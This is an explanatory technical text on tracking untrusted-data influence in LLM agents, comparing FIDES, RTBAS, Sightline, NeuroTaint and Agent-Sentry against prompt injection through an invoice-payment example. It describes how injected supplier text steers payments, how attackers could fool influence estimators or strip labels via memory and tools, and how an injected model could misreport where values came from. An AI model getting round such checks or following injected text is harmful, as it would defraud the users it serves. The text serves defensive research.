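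Suppose the `notes` field on invoice 4417 reads: "Our Lyon warehouse closes for August, so please pay us before then." The agent might quote this sentence in an email to a colleague, or write instead that the supplier's French depot will soon shut for a month. It might schedule the payment for today instead of the usual date, in a call that contains none of the note's words. Or it might ignore the note and pay on the usual date. A perfect tracker would mark the first three actions as influenced by the supplier and leave the fourth unmarked.

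### Over-tainting and under-tainting

FIDES labels each response as influenced by everything in the conversation. This catches all three influenced actions but also marks the fourth, which was not influenced, an error called over-tainting. Needless labels then build up over the conversation, which security researchers call label creep. A tracker that looks only for copied strings would find the quoted sentence but miss the paraphrase and the earlier payment date, which is the opposite error, under-tainting.

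*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels are needless in ordinary software. In model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Most labels were therefore justified, but a single needless "untrusted" label is enough to block a payment.

Labels also don't show how much an input influenced the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, when none of an input reaches the output, to full, when the output preserves all of it. The note might affect the payment date by one bit, but FIDES would give the call the same integrity label as an email that quotes the whole note.

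### Regenerating from the inputs that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that the model needed. The model first answers a request $x$ with its full context $C$, which gives an answer $y$. The system then considers a less restrictive label $L'$ and keeps only the documents $C_{L'}$ that this label allows. It accepts the smaller context if

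$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{L'}) \le \lambda,$$

where $U$ measures how readily the model would produce $y$ and $\lambda$ is the loss that the developer tolerates. Finally, the model answers again from the smaller context, and the application uses only the new answer.

For invoice 4417, the model might propose a payment on the usual date. The system removes the supplier's text and finds that the model would propose almost the same call without it. The model then generates the call again from the trusted data alone, and the system treats the new call as trusted. If a note in the supplier's text had led the model to propose paying today, that call would probably be much less likely without the note, so the system would keep it labeled untrusted.

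The last step provides the guarantee. The influence test can make mistakes, and an attacker can mislead it, but the new answer can't contain or follow text that the model didn't receive. A wrong test makes the answer less useful without making its label wrong. (One small signal remains, since untrusted text can affect whether the system finds an acceptable smaller context at all.)

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 agent conversations with Llama-2, now an old model. In each conversation the agent called a retrieval tool, and in 20 of them the answer didn't need the untrusted material the tool returned. The method improved the label in 17 of those 20 cases with the smaller model and in 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked in only 9 cases with the smaller model and 16 with the larger.

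Longer texts were harder. On questions about news articles, the smaller model improved 57% of the labels that could be improved. In 23% of the cases where it chose a less restrictive label, it had dropped a document that the answer needed, so the new answer could be worse. These experiments measured labels and answers but did not test resistance to attacks.

The method can also recover useful data that FIDES would mark as untrusted. If the account number in the PDF also appears in the supplier register, the model can generate the payment again from the register. But a supplier can add distracting text that prevents the system from finding a less restrictive label, and the payment then has to wait for approval.

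The amount of computation depends on the number of labels. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", one comparison is enough. If each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 16,384 possible combinations. This matters for a company that labels data by supplier. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could accommodate such a method but left it out for simplicity.

### Masking data and asking the user

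Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, applied selective labels to agents that call tools. RTBAS divides the conversation into labelled regions, such as the fields of an invoice, and repeats these steps for each action:

1. A screener marks the regions on which the next action depends.
2. The program joins the labels of those regions.
3. It masks every region with a more restrictive label than the result.
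4. The model chooses a tool call from the masked conversation.
5. If the label breaks the tool's policy, the program asks the user before running the call.
6. The tool's result receives both its own label and the label of the call.

If the employee just asks the agent to pay invoice 4417, the screener should mark the request and the trusted records. The program then masks `notes`, and the payment can run. If the employee asks the agent to follow any timing request from the supplier, the screener should also mark `notes`. The call then becomes untrusted, and the program prompts the employee to confirm it.

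Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. A small open model supplies the attention weights, and a trained network turns them into a decision for each region. This network was right 81% of the time on test data.

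As with permissive propagation, the guarantee doesn't depend on the screener's accuracy. If the screener marks `notes` unnecessarily, the employee gets a question that could have been avoided. If it fails to mark `notes`, the program masks the field and the model has to work without it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policies. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without an attack, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. These losses were much larger in the Slack tasks, where agents often have to act on what they read on untrusted websites. Completion in those tasks fell to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener.

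The test program skipped every call that would have needed confirmation, so no user approved or refused any calls. The task results could therefore improve with a user present, but the security results don't show how often a user would approve a harmful call. RTBAS also depends on correct labels. In one test case, a possible injection was in text labelled as the user's own, so RTBAS didn't track it. RTBAS treats any region without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label `notes` gets no protection for that region.

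A second test covered accidental leaks in 37 tasks from simulated payment, flight-booking and shopping services. A system that always requested confirmation did so needlessly in 11 tasks, compared with three for the language-model screener and six for the attention screener. Each screener also failed to request confirmation in four tasks that needed it, although masking kept the private data out of the call. RTBAS roughly doubled the cost and time of AgentDojo's banking tasks, to about 3 cents and 9 seconds per task.

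### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (2026) measures influence directly, which takes less compute than generating the answer again. It calculates how much a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the model's output. Its guarantee covers only tiny changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole note were different.

Xu and colleagues proved that such measurements fail when the model is confident. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gave to the token it chose, $u$ the numbers that represent an input, and $J$ a measure of how $u$ affects the model's scores before they become probabilities. Then

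$$\lVert \nabla_u \log p \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,\lVert J \rVert.$$

If the model gives its answer a probability of 99.99%, the factor $1-p$ is 0.0001, and the measured sensitivity is close to zero even if the note determined the answer. Probabilities this high are common for short decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice.

Removing one input at a time has a different weakness. If the supplier makes the same request in `notes` and in the PDF, removing either copy leaves the other, so neither appears to matter. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of an input. They scored each method by how often it ranked the real influence above an unrelated text, so guessing would score 50%. With the copies added, the score for removing one input at a time fell from 93–97% to 54–69%. Permissive propagation and RTBAS avoid this problem when both copies have the same untrusted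 label, because they remove or mask everything with that label together.

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, records how strongly each part of the model's attention focuses on each input. Because a model also reads text that it doesn't use, a trained classifier then estimates which inputs the model used. The developer sets the maximum share of real influences that the tool may miss, and the tool sets its threshold from labelled examples. With that maximum at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the needless labels across four models, and each call took 0.2 seconds or less. If the model is closed, an open model can process the recorded prompt and output instead.

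In a test on AgentDojo conversations with a 5% limit, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, while RTBAS's attention signal removed at most 15.7%. None of the 34 calls that carried out an attack passed a policy like FIDES's, but with so few calls, the true pass rate could still be around 8%.

The 1% or 5% limit holds on average, and only if new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An invoice written to evade the classifier breaks that assumption, so the limit is not a security guarantee. Xu and colleagues also proved that an input can decide a model's output even if the model barely reads it, so a faint signal can't establish that `notes` had no effect.

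### Reconstructing flows after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the agent has acted. It builds a graph of where each piece of data came from and which later steps could have used it. Then, for each call to a sink, it looks for traces of the untrusted sources that the graph connects to that call.

NeuroTaint first looks for copied text. When an agent reads a source, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to the text, and the marker appears in a later call if the model copies it. It also measures how much of the source's wording reappears in the call. Either check could find the quoted sentence about the Lyon warehouse. Next, it converts the source and the call into embeddings to compare their meaning, which could link the note to the sentence about a French depot. For long documents, it repeats this comparison on small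 passages so that it doesn't miss one relevant sentence in a 30-page PDF.

If none of these checks finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the decision. It replaces the note with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the note influenced the payment. The test is sensible, but it relies on a language model's prediction of what another model would have done. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of a request that appears in two places.

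Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data reaches or influences a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline based on FIDES. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928 (precision 0.921, recall 0.935), and the baseline's was 0.522. The table shows how many scenarios of each kind each system flagged.

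| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text or markers | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Data from another session or agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but similar topics | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, other cases | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in the row on similar topics. Nearly everything the accounts agent writes is about invoices, payments and deliveries, so NeuroTaint might raise many more false alarms on it than its overall precision suggests.

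The comparison with FIDES also calls for caution. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. On InjecAgent, which they didn't build, the two systems scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version). On the benchmark Cai and colleagues built, FIDES found nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. Leaving those four out would raise its score to about 0.58.

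More fundamentally, the baseline looks for known paths from a source to a sink. Within one conversation, the actual FIDES design would also cover a payment that the note influenced without appearing in it, if its labels were applied correctly. The baseline's 23 misses among decision-only flows are therefore weak evidence about that design. FIDES would still mark the harmless cases as tainted.

The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES can stop a payment, while NeuroTaint can only explain a payment after it has been made. Cai and colleagues exclude attacks that use images, other media or look-alike characters, so the benchmark doesn't cover some of the ways a supplier could hide text in a PDF.

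### Labels lost in memory and between agents

Suppose the agent reads the note and saves the memory "This supplier wants early payment." Four days later, an employee starts a new conversation and asks the agent to plan the week's payments. If the memory store kept only the sentence, the program has no record that it came from a supplier and might treat it as the company's own instruction. The same thing can happen when an agent that reads invoices sends a plain-text summary to another agent that pays them.

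NeuroTaint addresses this by storing the label in a metadata field beside the saved text. It also saves its graph at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next. This explains most of its advantage on the 30 TaintBench scenarios that involve data from another session or agent.

Summaries need labels too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that stores each summary or paraphrase as a derived record, which inherits the restrictions of all its sources. A separate language model compares each proposed output with the protected records and allows or blocks it. This check depends on the model's judgement, unlike the inheritance rule, which is fixed.

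*SPA*, a design for agents that keep data between requests, also labels the reason for an action. If a step $s$ uses the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

$$\lambda(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n),$$

where $pc$ is the label of the conditions under which the step runs. Suppose a program saves the fixed sentence "pay early" only when a quarantined model finds such a request in `notes`. The sentence itself is trusted, but $pc$ is untrusted, so the saved memory is untrusted too.

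Tools can also remove labels. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that accepts private data and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send its user a private message, read it back and treat it as public. The accounts agent could lose an integrity label in the same way if it saved a supplier's claim as a comment in the accounts software and later read the comment as a trusted company record. To prevent this, the software would have to store the original label with the comment.

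These records can also help investigate fraud, but only if nobody can alter them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found few reports of logs that show whether they have been altered. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the complete chain from source to outcome. For the accounts agent, the company should keep labels and logs where the agent can't edit them.

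### The source of a single argument

A single label for a whole call hides differences between its arguments. In a payment, the account number may come from the supplier register, the amount from an employee's approval and the date from the supplier's note. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records the sources of each argument separately, and whether the model copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it.

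Agent-Sentry learns from earlier, legitimate runs which combinations of actions and sources are normal. It allows or blocks the clear cases, then checks sensitive values in the remaining calls against a list of known values from trusted sources. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

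The weak point is the agent's own report of where each argument came from. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust these reports, because an injection could lead the model to list the supplier register as the source of a fraudster's account number. A program can catch that error by looking up the number, but it can't so easily check a date labelled as worked out from several documents. The system also doesn't resolve ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

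Even a correct source record doesn't establish that a value is right. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influenced an action and what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause a payment without giving the company any reason to make it.

### Guarantees and estimates

The consequence of a missed influence shows which methods can support a guarantee.

| Method | When it acts | If it misses an influence |
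|---|---|---|
| Labels from every input, as in FIDES | Before the call | Does not arise within a conversation |
| Permissive propagation | Before the call | The model answers without that input |
| RTBAS | Before the call | The model acts without that input |
| Sightline | Before the call | An untrusted call may count as trusted |
| Agent-Sentry | Before the call | An injected call may run |
| NeuroTaint | After the call | The audit leaves out the flow |

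The first three can support a guarantee because they either label an input or keep it away from the final answer. The provenance gate for typed decisions works similarly, by repeating the question without the unauthorised text. All of these guarantees depend on correct source labels, and in RTBAS a person can still approve a harmful call. Sightline, Agent-Sentry and NeuroTaint estimate influence, so an attacker can get past them by finding a case where the estimate is wrong.

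An estimate can still make a guaranteed method more efficient. The accounts application could use Sightline to choose which inputs to keep, then have the model regenerate the `schedule_payment` call using only those inputs. A wrong estimate would then lead to an unnecessary approval or a less useful answer, but it wouldn't make the application treat an untrusted payment as trusted.
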